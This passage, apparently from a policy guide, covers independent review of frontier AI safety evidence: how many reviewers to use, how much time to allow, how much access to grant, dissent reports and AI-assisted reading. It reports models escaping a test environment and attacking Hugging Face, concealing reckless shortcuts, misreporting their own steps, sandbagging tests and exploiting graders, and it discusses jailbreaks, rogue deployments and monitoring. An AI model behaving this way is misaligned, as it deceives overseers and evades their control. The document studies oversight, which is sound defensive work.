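| The adviser's role was unclear | Reviewers "provide input" | A one-page written brief for each reviewer |
| The adviser had not read the reports | The comments would fit any model | Comments on particular transcripts or calculations |
| The authors presented the work as complete | Reviewers saw slides instead of evidence | A list of the documents each reviewer opened |
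| A grave hazard became "tolerable" on weak grounds | A risk rating falls shortly before launch | The new evidence that justified the change |

### How many reviewers, and with which skills

Adding reviewers helps a lot only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, and they miss flaws independently, three reviewers together would find about 94% of flaws (1 − 0.4³).

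Now imagine that a fifth of the flaws come from an assumption shared by the whole department, such as that its standard software draws out a model's full ability. No reviewer from the department will catch those. For each reviewer still to find 60% overall, they must find 75% of the rest, and three of them together will find:

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.25^3) \approx 79\%$$

Replace one of the three with an outsider who has a 60% chance of finding any flaw, including those the department can't see. The share rises to 90%:

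$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (1 - 0.25^2 \times 0.4) = 90\%$$

These figures are invented. The outsider is no better a reviewer than the colleague they replaced, so the improvement comes entirely from not sharing the department's assumption. A fourth reviewer from the same department would add less than one percentage point.

For a serious biological risk, four reviewers is a sensible starting point:

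- a biologist with relevant laboratory experience who did not write the tasks;
- a specialist in testing models, who can judge whether the testers drew out the full ability and whether the statistics support the conclusion;
- a security engineer who knows how people get around safeguards;
- a generalist who reads the entire safety case and checks that its parts fit together.

At least one reviewer should work for another organisation. The group also needs a generalist, because only someone who reads both the biology and the safeguards evidence will see when each assessment relies on the other. For example, the biologist may accept a high biology score because the safeguards look strong, while the engineer accepts mediocre safeguards because the score looks low. The generalist is the easiest reviewer to leave out, because the other three seem to cover everything.

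A small company may manage with two reviewers, one of them from outside the company. Whatever the number, each reviewer should sign for a defined part of the evidence.

Two teams should also avoid reviewing each other's models in turn. If reviewers know that the other team will judge their work next month, they have a good reason to be lenient. Long relationships create a milder version of this problem, which is why US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years.

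### OpenAI's dissent report

OpenAI wants someone outside the training team to write a dissent report for each frontier reinforcement learning run. That person must look for holes in the safety case and assess the risk independently, as 卜 reports for the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The training team has to reply before senior leaders review the case.

The independent assessment is the best part of this design because it requires the critic to state the overall risk. If a critic only lists weaknesses, readers have to guess whether they matter, and the training team can answer each one separately without reconsidering its conclusion.

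OpenAI designed the procedure for training runs, but it would suit a release equally well. For the invented model, a dissenter might usefully report that the uncertainty interval reaches 52%, above the 50% threshold, that five attempts per task could raise the success rate to about 83%, and that the test left out weapon production. The dissenter would then conclude that the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold and should use the stronger safeguards until a test with 200 tasks shows otherwise. The training team might reply that it had already let the model make several attempts and the score did not change, which would be a good answer if the team attached the results.

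A developer that copies this procedure should add three rules. The safety officer should choose the author, since a training team would be tempted to pick a friendly one. The author should write an initial estimate of the risk before reading the team's conclusion, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The senior leaders should receive the original dissent and the reply in full, not a summary by the training team.

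### Does an assigned critic improve decisions?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly under the name "devil's advocacy". In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but were less satisfied and less willing to keep working together. That is a problem for a company that needs its reviewers and engineers to cooperate on the next model. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone.

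Critics who actually disagree seem to work even better than critics assigned to play devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared the two in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) and found that people who sincerely held a minority view prompted more and better solutions from the group. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found in 2002 that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their first choice.

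These experiments used short exercises and small groups, and none tested a written report that a team must answer in front of people with a veto. They support having an assigned critic rather than none. They suggest that the safety officer should first ask whether anyone in the company already doubts the case, and make that person the critic. If nobody does, an assigned critic is a decent substitute.

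### One team of reviewers or many

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July is partly about whether reviewers should form a separate team or work within other teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody appeared to have lost their job, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it goes public.

OpenAI denies having disbanded the team and points out that its research leaders for the different risks all report to the head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin acknowledged that TNW should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing. They disagree mainly about whether a team still exists if its work is divided by subject among people in other teams, so an outsider can judge the arrangement without settling that question.

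According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the reported change came days after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's systems is a cybersecurity matter, escaping the test environment is a containment failure, and a model doing either against its developer's wishes is an alignment problem. Three specialists could each investigate their own part well without anyone assessing how likely the whole sequence was to happen again.

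Besides speeding up fixes, spreading reviewers across engineering teams helps them keep up with a technology that changes every few months. A separate team may not learn of a design choice until it is hard to change.

A specialist who works inside the team that builds the model counts at most as an "independent person" under IEC 61508. Reporting to the head of safety helps protect the specialist's independence, but it helps less if the head of safety reports through research, as a newsletter claimed.

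A large developer should have both specialists in each team and a small central review group, perhaps five people with their own budget. The specialists can find and fix problems, and the central group can read the combined evidence before each important decision. The central group doesn't need to repeat the tests. Its members should not have advised on the model during its development, because by launch day the embedded specialists will be reviewing some of their own advice.

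A separate team is also easier to abolish than a duty in someone's contract. Before the Preparedness dispute, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's mission and did not review safety evidence, so the case shows only how easily a company can dissolve a separate team.

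### Who may remove a reviewer

The head of a project should have no say in removing the people who review it. The safety officer should appoint the internal reviewers, and a board committee should approve any removal during a review. A company must still be able to remove a reviewer for leaking secrets or doing careless work, but it should write down the reason and let the reviewer respond to it in front of the committee.

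OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 shows why the reason for a dismissal needs to be clear. The company alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, the employees said they had acted within the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but any reviewer who works with outside experts, as many should, now has reason to ask which conversations could get them fired.

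Outside reviewers face a different pressure, because a developer can choose not to invite them back. A contract that covers several reviews, with a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, reduces this pressure. The developer should also tell its board whenever it replaces an outside reviewer, and let the departing reviewer speak to the board without management present.

### When an AI system reads the evidence

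Reviewers increasingly need AI to get through the material, since one test can produce thousands of long transcripts. Developers also use AI to produce the evidence. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines include using AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments. Anthropic plans to have AI analyse the logs of all its critical development work.

Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being good at deception and at hiding evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof in that case, and careful attention to whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

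A model that reviews evidence about itself or a closely related model is not independent in any of the senses above. It may share the tested model's blind spots even if it is not deceptive. A transcript can also contain text that influences the AI reading it, such as a confident explanation of why a suspicious action was harmless. Using a model from another developer reduces these problems. If the evidence is too secret to leave the company, the reviewer can run an openly available model on the company's computers.

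The more ordinary danger is that people stop looking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer that was usually right about when to act. When it failed to point out a problem, they missed the problem about 41% of the time, while students without a computer missed the same problems about 3% of the time. Professional reviewers may do better, but they'll also be more tired and have far more to read.

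Checking only what the AI flags would not reveal this kind of error. Say an AI reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 40 as worrying. A human who reads those 40 will learn about false alarms and nothing about what the AI missed. The human should therefore also read a random sample of the other 9,960. If 300 of them turn out to be clean, the highest rate of missed problems $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies:

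$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

This gives an upper limit of about 1%, so there could still be almost 100 worrying transcripts among those the AI passed. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean transcripts. Random sampling can show whether an AI reader often misses worrying transcripts, but it can't rule out a few very dangerous ones.

Before signing, a human reviewer should do at least the following, however good the AI is:

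1. Read the original transcripts behind the results that matter most. With twenty biology tasks, that means all twenty.
2. Open the source of every quotation and figure on which the conclusion depends.
3. Read a random sample of what the AI did not flag.
4. Compare the files the AI received with a list of the tests that staff actually ran, taken from logs that the model could not alter.
5. Explain in their own words, without the AI's summary, why the evidence supports the conclusion.

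The fourth check is easy to forget because an AI can summarise a folder perfectly without mentioning a test that someone left out of it.

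## Setting the review time

Reading original transcripts, tracing figures to their sources and sampling what an AI reader passed over takes days. Before deciding whether to deploy a model, a developer has to allow time for testers to run the tests, for reviewers to read and challenge the results, and then for the company to act on what the reviewers find, for example by repeating a test or strengthening a safeguard. When developers publish a figure for testing time, it usually covers only running the tests.

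### Why reading time disappears first

Suppose the developer of the invented model plans to launch 40 working days after training ends, with 20 days for tests, 15 for review and 5 for fixing problems. The final version of the model arrives 5 days late, and faulty test software delays the work by another 8 days. The total delay is about a third of the schedule, but if the launch date doesn't move, it cuts the time for review and fixes by 65%, from 20 days to 7.

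Review comes last in the schedule, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. It is also unusually easy to shorten without anyone noticing, because a skipped test leaves an empty row in the results table, while an unread transcript leaves no gap unless reviewers list what they opened.

Fixing a problem with the evidence can take longer than finding it. A reviewer might reasonably ask for 200 dangerous tasks instead of twenty, to narrow the uncertainty around the score of 30%. If a biologist needs two hours to write and check each task, the 180 extra tasks take 360 hours, or three weeks for three biologists working full time. Two days before a launch, managers can only ignore the request or cancel the announcement, and reviewers who know this may not ask.

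### From months to days at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after running its new tests for catastrophic risk in a single week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a *Washington Post* report that safety staff felt pressure to meet the leadership's launch date, and that the company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. One anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process."

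OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its Preparedness team told the *Post* that one week was enough to complete the tests because the company had rehearsed them, Futurism reports, but conceded that the company had squeezed the timing. "This [was] just not the best way to do it," the same person said, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

Both accounts could be true. A week may well be enough to run rehearsed tests, but that doesn't show that anyone had time to dispute the results. The party invitations suggest that the leadership did not expect the results to change the launch date. However, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that outside experts also tested versions of the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

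In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

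A month of testing in 2023 is not directly comparable with a month now, because testers then had to invent many of their methods, and automation has since made tests much faster to run. But TechBriefly also reports that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. Automation does little to speed up the human work of noticing something odd, thinking of an explanation and checking it.

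In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six after missing a deadline by three days. Anthropic reported that its teams used the three extra days to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, which improved the evaluations. This is weak evidence because the company was explaining its own lapse, but it is one of the few public accounts of what a little more time achieved. The longer interval reduces the time pressure on each round of tests but leaves a model's growing abilities unmeasured for up to twice as long.

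### How many days outside evaluators get

Developers rarely publish how long their own reviewers spent reading the safety evidence. They more often disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model before its release, and miclchen has collected these figures. An AI model did much of the research for the list, with human spot checks. The list omits models without a stated duration, so it may not represent the industry. The last row of the table comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

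| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
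| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
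| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None, reportedly |

The 2026 figures are all 8 days or less, whereas METR had two or three weeks with some of the 2025 models, which were less capable. Eight days may be plenty of time to run a finished set of biology questions but too little to design a new experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Apollo was right to say so, since a rushed opinion could have been mistaken for an endorsement.

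The table doesn't show how long the developer had to respond to the findings. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and delivered preliminary results 22 days later, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. METR's work on o1-preview ended three days before launch. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its figures should publish this response time as well as the review time.

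Some errors are found only after more people have had time to look. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to correct the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The same kind of mistake could affect a test related to weapons or hacking.

### Twenty-four hours before internal use

Reviews before internal deployment can be even shorter. In February 2026, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a team assessed whether the model might act against the company. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as it did well enough in tests run during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives an unusually frank account of what the 24-hour review achieved.

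The team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it refused. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests to see how the model would behave. The team found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, but saw no sign of coherent hidden goals. Research leaders allowed internal use.

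The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which was that early versions of the model took reckless shortcuts in long working sessions and occasionally tried to hide them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. It later concluded that the 24-hour limit had encouraged the team to look for blatant failures, and that a rehearsal on an earlier version would have helped.

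More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic's automated auditor did poorly at imitating very long sessions, and the small test group could not reproduce the variety of ordinary work. Attempts to get round restrictions were also rare. Monitoring found them in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

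The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. This supports reserving some of reviewers' hours for the weeks after deployment, but it doesn't justify shortening the review beforehand, since a model that can damage the company's systems may do so in its first week. Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise for future models. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule, under which Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before most staff could use them for coding.

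### The time figures in the EU Code

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires that evaluators have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable period for most risks and most kinds of test. Because this is an example and not a strict minimum, a signatory that allows ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but it should be able to explain why its case is unusual.

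| Subject | Time in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | Adequate time, with at least 20 business days as the example |
| Searching for outside evaluators | Early efforts, with a public call open for 20 business days as the example |
| Confirming the safety framework | At least two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |
| Sending the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
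| Deliberately changing a released model | A full risk assessment and updated report before the changed version goes on the market |
| Updating the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

Outside evaluators must get adequate time on the same terms. GPT-5 is the only model in the table of outside evaluations for which an evaluator clearly had access for at least 20 business days before release. Most of the releases in the table came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and an evaluator that reuses established tests may need less time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, also uses 20 business days, but for substantially new systems.

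The 20 days cover testing and the testers' own analysis. The Code gives no figure for how long an independent reviewer should get to challenge that analysis, and it doesn't include time among the resources that management must provide to people with assigned responsibilities. A company could therefore give its testers a month and give its risk officer an afternoon to review their work.

The rule on late reports has a similar weakness. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may release a model with only an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and send the detailed test results three weeks later. That may be tolerable for a regulator, which can still order a recall, but the company's own reviewers should never accept an interim version, because they have to judge the evidence before the release.

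### A budget of 200 hours

The best way to set the review time is to add up the hours of work. Suppose the safety case for the invented model makes 40 claims, such as "the twenty tasks cover the main steps in making a weapon", and each takes two hours to check on average. Reviewers also want to repeat the eight most important analyses, at ten hours each. The middle column of this table gives the full time budget, and the last column gives one for a company with only 60 hours for the review.

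| Work | Full review | Shortened review |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 40 claims, 80 hours | 10 claims, 20 hours |
| Repeating key analyses | 8 analyses, 80 hours | 2 analyses, 20 hours |
| Dissent report | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Replies and meetings | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 200 hours | 60 hours |

Three reviewers who spend half their working week on the review provide 60 hours a week and need 3.3 weeks. If they fit it around their normal jobs and manage six hours a week each, they need 11 weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just over ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so an 11-week review could finish after the company had released its next model.

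Adding reviewers shortens the review only up to a point. Ten people working half time could in theory do 200 hours in a week, but one of them would need that whole week to write the dissent report, and the people who wrote the safety case cannot reply to the report until it is written.

Starting early is more effective, because reviewers can check the tasks, thresholds and statistical methods before the final model exists. If those checks account for 60 of the 200 hours, the remaining 140 take 2.3 weeks. Rehearsals also help, because they expose faulty software before it takes up reviewers' reading time.

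### Cutting the review openly

If the launch schedule leaves one week for review, three reviewers working half time can do 30% of the work. They may be tempted to cut the time for each claim from two hours to 36 minutes, and the time for each analysis to less than three hours, then report that the review covered everything. Readers of that report could not tell how shallow the review was.

It is better to do part of the review properly and say what was left out. The safety officer should rank the claims by how much the conclusion depends on them, and the reviewers should start at the top. Their report should list the 30 claims they did not check and the six analyses they did not repeat. Without that list, "we found no serious errors" would be misleading. If four of the 40 claims were wrong and the reviewers checked ten at random, they would miss all four about 30% of the time.

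The company should then limit the deployment according to what reviewers have checked. If nobody has checked the claims about how the model behaves with internet access, the company can release the model without it. If nobody has checked how well the safeguards withstand determined attackers, the company can start with a few hundred customers whose identities it knows.

Sometimes the company can also drop a question altogether by assuming that the invented model has crossed the threshold and applying the stronger safeguards. Suppose 15 claims and four of the key analyses concern only whether the model is below the threshold. Dropping them saves 70 hours and shortens the review to 2.2 weeks. Anthropic does something similar when it goes into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold because it already has the necessary safeguards. The conclusion then depends on the safeguards,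 so the reviewers still need to do all the work on those.

### When the clock starts, restarts and stops the launch

A promise of three weeks for review means little if the project team can decide when they begin. Three rules help protect the review time.

**The three-week review starts when the evidence is complete.** The safety officer should keep a list of what the reviewers must receive, including the final test results, the original transcripts, the safety case and a description of the exact model and safeguards that the company intends to deploy. The officer, not the project team, confirms that the reviewers have everything on the list. Reviewers may read drafts earlier, but the project team can't count those days towards the three weeks. Otherwise it could send incomplete evidence on the first day and the important results on the last.

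**The review period restarts if the model or its safeguards change.** Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that further testing by outsiders confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute itself was unable to verify the final version. The new safeguards may have worked well, but the institute's experts were the obvious people to check them because they had broken the old ones, and restarting the review period would have given them time to do so.

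After a small change, the safety officer can restart only the parts of the review that depend on it, as the EU Code allows when earlier work remains appropriate. Restarting the entire review every time would mean never finishing it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slow biology trials on an earlier version of the model, then used quick automated tests to check that the final version had comparable abilities. This compromise is sensible if a reviewer examines the comparison.

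**If the review is unfinished when its time runs out, the launch should wait by default.** Whoever has the power to override that default should have to do so in writing. The company should schedule the launch for a set number of working days after the evidence is complete and keep the calendar date private until the review ends. A public date, a booked venue or a contract with a delivery deadline makes it harder to act on the reviewers' findings. Even the largest companies can move a launch date. OpenAI delayed Astra earlier in 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026).

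### What a delay costs

A serious objection is that waiting can do harm. Users go without a better tool for medicine, research or work. People who defend computer systems may need access to a model that finds security flaws before attackers get a similar one. Delay can even keep a less safe model in use. For example, OpenAI found Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than the model it replaced. A developer that waits may also lose customers and influence to a less careful rival.

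A rough calculation shows when these costs outweigh the benefit of a review. Suppose each week of delay costs the company and its users $50 million, so a three-week review costs $150 million. If the worst plausible outcome would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that outcome by at least 0.015 percentage points. If the worst plausible outcome would cost $1 billion, the review would have to lower the chance by at least 15 percentage points, which is very unlikely. A minor update to a weak model should therefore get a much shorter review than a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

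The company can also shorten the delay for the people who would benefit most by limiting the release to them. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners to defend important software and did not release it to the public. A limited release still needs its own review, but reviewers have fewer users and uses to consider.

Competition is harder to deal with, because each developer can cite the others as a reason to hurry. If all of them allowed 20 business days for evaluation, none would fall behind by doing so, but the Code's figure is not firm enough to guarantee that. A developer acting alone can still shorten the wait by relieving its reviewers of other work. In the 200-hour example, moving three reviewers from six hours a week to half time brings the launch forward by almost eight weeks while still covering every claim.

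## Giving reviewers access to models, data and people

Three reviewers who can each spend half their working week on a review will find little if they receive only a results table. For the invented model, the table might have a single line showing that it solved 6 of 20 dangerous tasks. Reviewers need access to the model, the records behind the score and the people who produced it to check whether the result supports the conclusion. Developers have reasons to withhold some of this, and a few of those reasons are good.

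### Errors that a summary hides

Reviewers should start with the version that the company will deploy, including its instructions, tools and safeguards. Results depend partly on that set-up, as OpenAI notes in its advice on outside evaluations. A reviewer who sees only results from an earlier version with weaker tools could approve a system that nobody has tested.

Reviewers also need a version of the model without refusal training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same as a failure in a results table. Suppose the invented model refused 8 of the 20 tasks and solved 6 of the 12 it attempted. Its success rate is 30% across all 20 tasks but 50% on those it attempted, which meets the threshold. An attacker who got around the refusals might have a model that capable.

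Reviewers can use raw transcripts to see why each attempt failed. If a model solved 6 of 20 tasks but the testing software crashed during four of the others, its score should be 6 of 16, or 38%, rather than 30%. Transcripts can also show that a score is too high, for instance because the model found the answer in a file that a tester had left accessible.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers should see the original text, because a summary might omit a remark such as "this looks like a test, so I should do badly". A remark like that is good evidence that a model isn't behaving naturally, although innocent reasoning proves little, as Opus 4.6 showed.

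Failed and discarded tests are easy to overlook because nobody reports them. If the invented model's true success rate were 50%, it would score six or fewer on a single twenty-task test about 6% of the time. If the testers ran the test five times with fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score, the chance of reporting six or fewer would rise to 26%. Something like this can happen without anyone cheating, because surprisingly high scores are the ones that make people look for a software fault, and once they find one they drop the run.

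Monitoring logs record behaviour that no test provoked. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. A reviewer with only the test results would not have known about those failures.

Reviewers need computing power to check, for example, whether allowing five attempts per task would raise a model's score. Some tests are too expensive to repeat. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI estimated the worst case by retraining the model to be dangerous, and had outside assessors review the method. Reviewing the method is a reasonable substitute for repeating the test, though it may miss mistakes in how the testers carried it out.

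Finally, reviewers need to talk to the staff who ran the tests. A tester may know something nobody wrote down, such as that better software arrived the day after the last run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that such interviews "help you find your blind spots."

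### Does deeper access change the findings?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the goal within three days. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not identify the goal.

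The experiment used one model and only one team had restricted access, so the fourth team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Still, most outside evaluators have had access closer to the fourth team's than to the other three teams'.

Evaluators have begun to get more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could hardly have judged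 this from a public model, because the answer depends partly on what the companies' monitors would catch.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports it. So does an earlier joint project with OpenAI, described in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The project found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. An evaluator needs several snapshots from training to see such a trend.

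*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help readers, who can't easily tell now whether "independently tested" means six days of sending messages to a model or four months inside the company.

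### What Anthropic shows its staff and outside reviewers

Anthropic shares its final Risk Reports unredacted with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. The public version can omit more, for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. It removed even the title of one appendix from the contents list of the first Risk Report, from February 2026.

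The company can't easily mislead the public unnoticed when any of 200 readers can compare the two versions and complain. These readers are a weaker check on the decision, because they receive the finished report, which contains the company's account of the evidence, not the transcripts.

When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it gives them a nearly complete report. It may redact only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights; sensitivity or fear of a leak is not a sufficient reason. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions or of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

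The timing is less impressive, because reviewers' comments may appear after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may appear as late as 37 days after the board received it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs.

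The policy also entitles reviewers to the report and some time for follow-up questions, but not to the model, the transcripts or the logs. If the report on the invented model didn't mention the eight refusals, a reviewer could read all of it and still believe that the model had failed fourteen tasks.

### Inside OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs promise auditors enough access to verify a safety case and call for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do in training, testing and internal use, 卜 reports. A reviewer can use these records to check whether the list of tests is complete. Staff can request raw transcripts during an investigation into serious misbehaviour. How much access auditors get will depend on who decides what is enough.

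OpenAI is now working with four outside groups. According to OpenAI's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, what they can receive depends on the assessment and includes model snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest to date.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is another of the groups, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and can also see unedited reasoning, many old transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to the access OpenAI employees have. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive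 the complete findings.

Access to people has the tightest rules. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. Few employees will want to share an awkward fact in front of their employer, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff this autumn. According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

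Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is somewhat reasonable, because an informal remark may be wrong. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

### Access under the EU Code

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice is more specific than either company's rules. A signatory must give the teams that evaluate its model adequate access to it. As appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams must also get relevant training data and past test results, engineering support, and enough computing power for long or repeated runs.

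Once a model is released, the Code generally requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if it shows that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

These rules are good, but they apply to the people who test models. A risk officer or outside expert who reviews the testers' conclusions can rely only on the Code's general duty on resources, and might receive just a set of slides.

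### Theft, weapons and trade secrets

Every extra copy of a model's weights gives someone another chance to steal them, and a version that never refuses requests would be especially attractive to a thief. But reviewers seldom need their own copy. They can work in a secure room on the developer's computers, as OpenAI arranges for its embedded assessors. If they want to study the model's internal computations, they can write the analysis and watch a company engineer run it.

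Biological evidence is harder to handle, because a transcript in which the model succeeds may amount to instructions for a weapon. The company can have a biologist with security clearance read the full transcripts and give the other reviewers a version that keeps the scores, refusals and software errors but leaves out the methods. Anthropic's policy similarly allows it to divide a Risk Report among several outside reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section.

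In a split review, the generalist needs clearance too, so that at least one reviewer reads everything. Clearance also gives the company some power over who reviews it. For example, OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that rejects someone should give its board committee a written reason, because otherwise it could use security as an excuse to exclude its toughest critic.

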